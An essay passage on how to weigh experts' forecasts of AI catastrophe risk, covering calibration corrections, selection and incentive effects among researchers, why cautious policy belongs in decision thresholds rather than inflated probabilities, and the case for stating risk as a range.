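A correction borrowed from another subject may not suit AI risk forecasts. Forecasts by Bright Line Watch's political scientists needed a large correction in the middle of the probability scale but hardly any at the bottom. Dividing the odds of a 5% forecast by the factor that suited a 50% one would lower it to 0.9%, well below the rate at which events forecast at 5% happened. Nobody knows whether AI experts' forecasts would follow the same pattern.

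### Reasons and incentives

Selection can produce a gap between two groups of experts' risk estimates even if nobody in either group is biased. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 900 put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. Their average is 2.9%. If half of the worried researchers and 2% of the rest move into safety research, the new field has 68 people, and their average estimate is 15%. A journalist who asks only safety researchers will then get an average about five times as high as the full group's, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

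Agreement among the safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this doesn't show that they are wrong, since the people who left may have been the ones who understood the problem. Garfinkel made the same point about averaging the views of people who have long thought about AI risk, because those who find the arguments unconvincing tend to stop thinking about them. Arguments are also subject to selection, because people are eager to discuss a clever new reason to expect disaster, but someone who finds a flaw in it may not think the flaw worth publishing.

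AI researchers in general are also a selected group. People seldom spend a career building something they expect to be terrible, which would tend to lower the group's risk estimates. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, but they also have a motive to believe this. Response rates were similar across most of the groups of researchers that Grace and colleagues compared, so who chose to reply probably affected their results less than it affected those of the 2022 tournament.

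People at AI companies have incentives both to understate and to overstate risk. Employees who own shares gain if customers and regulators think the products are safe, just as the shuttle's engine-maker gained from confidence in its engines. But warnings can also help the company, because they make the technology sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is serious. An outsider can't easily tell which of these pressures is strongest, so knowing an expert's employer justifies checking their arguments but not adjusting their estimate by a fixed amount.

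Statements that go against a person's interests deserve somewhat more attention. A safety researcher who says the risk is lower than colleagues think, or a company employee who reports that a safeguard failed, probably has reasons other than self-interest. But it can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's 25% risk estimate, for example, could be an admission that hurts his company or an advertisement for it.

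Readers can check an expert's reasons more easily than the expert's motives. The collaboration traced much of the disagreement to a few questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A reader can ask any expert for a probability on each, and for an observation that would change it. The answers give the reader something to test, whether or not the expert is worried. An expert who can't name any such observation is asking readers to trust their temperament or reputation.

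### Keeping caution separate from probability

Much of the argument about whom to trust assumes that the right policy depends on the right number. Often it doesn't. A precaution that would prevent a loss is worth its cost when

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution / size of the loss

If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. A 0.12% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about ten million expected deaths. Several sceptics in the collaboration saw it this way. One called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high" and said they should lead to the same policy.

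The size of a risk estimate matters when precautions are expensive or carry dangers of their own. Halting a technology that could cure diseases might be worthwhile if the risk is 20% but a mistake if it is 0.12%. The size also matters when one danger competes with another for money, as in Shah's example of engineered diseases. An analyst who raises the estimate for one danger to be on the safe side can then draw money away from a worse one.

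Weather forecasters call the habit of overstating the chance of rain "wet bias". Nate Silver describes it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). When the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The forecasters had an understandable motive, because viewers blame the forecast when they get soaked without warning but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella on a sunny day.

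For many viewers the exaggeration was harmless, but it would mislead anyone who had worked out how likely rain must be before they should act. If moving a café's tables indoors costs a tenth as much as having them caught in the rain, the café should move them when the chance of rain is above 10%. When the real chance is 5% but the forecast is 20%, the café will move tables it should have left outside. If the owner learns of the bias and divides every forecast by four, they will treat an accurate forecast of 20% from another station as 5% and leave the tables out when they should be moved.

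Exaggerations can also multiply. An analyst who quadruples a risk estimate to be safe may pass it to an official who doubles it for the same reason, and a minister then sees a figure eight times too high without knowing that anyone has changed it.

There is still a good case for leaning towards warnings, because missing a catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm, and some disasters leave no chance to learn from the mistake. If a city evacuates whenever the chance of a deadly flood reaches 10%, and the forecasts are always exactly 10%, no flood will follow about nine in ten evacuations. The policy is still sensible, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The lean towards safety belongs in the 10% threshold, where the public can see it and argue about it, rather than in the forecasts.

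An expert who is deeply unsure about AI risk can give a range instead of inflating a single estimate. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability hides this. In its example, a die has one side known to have a star and three more that might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. An expert could likewise give a lower figure for AI risk that the evidence firmly supports and a higher one that it can't rule out. A cautious government could then openly plan for the higher figure. However, a range as wide as 0.1% to 20% is hard to prove wrong, and the Brier score can't be applied until the expert picks a single number.
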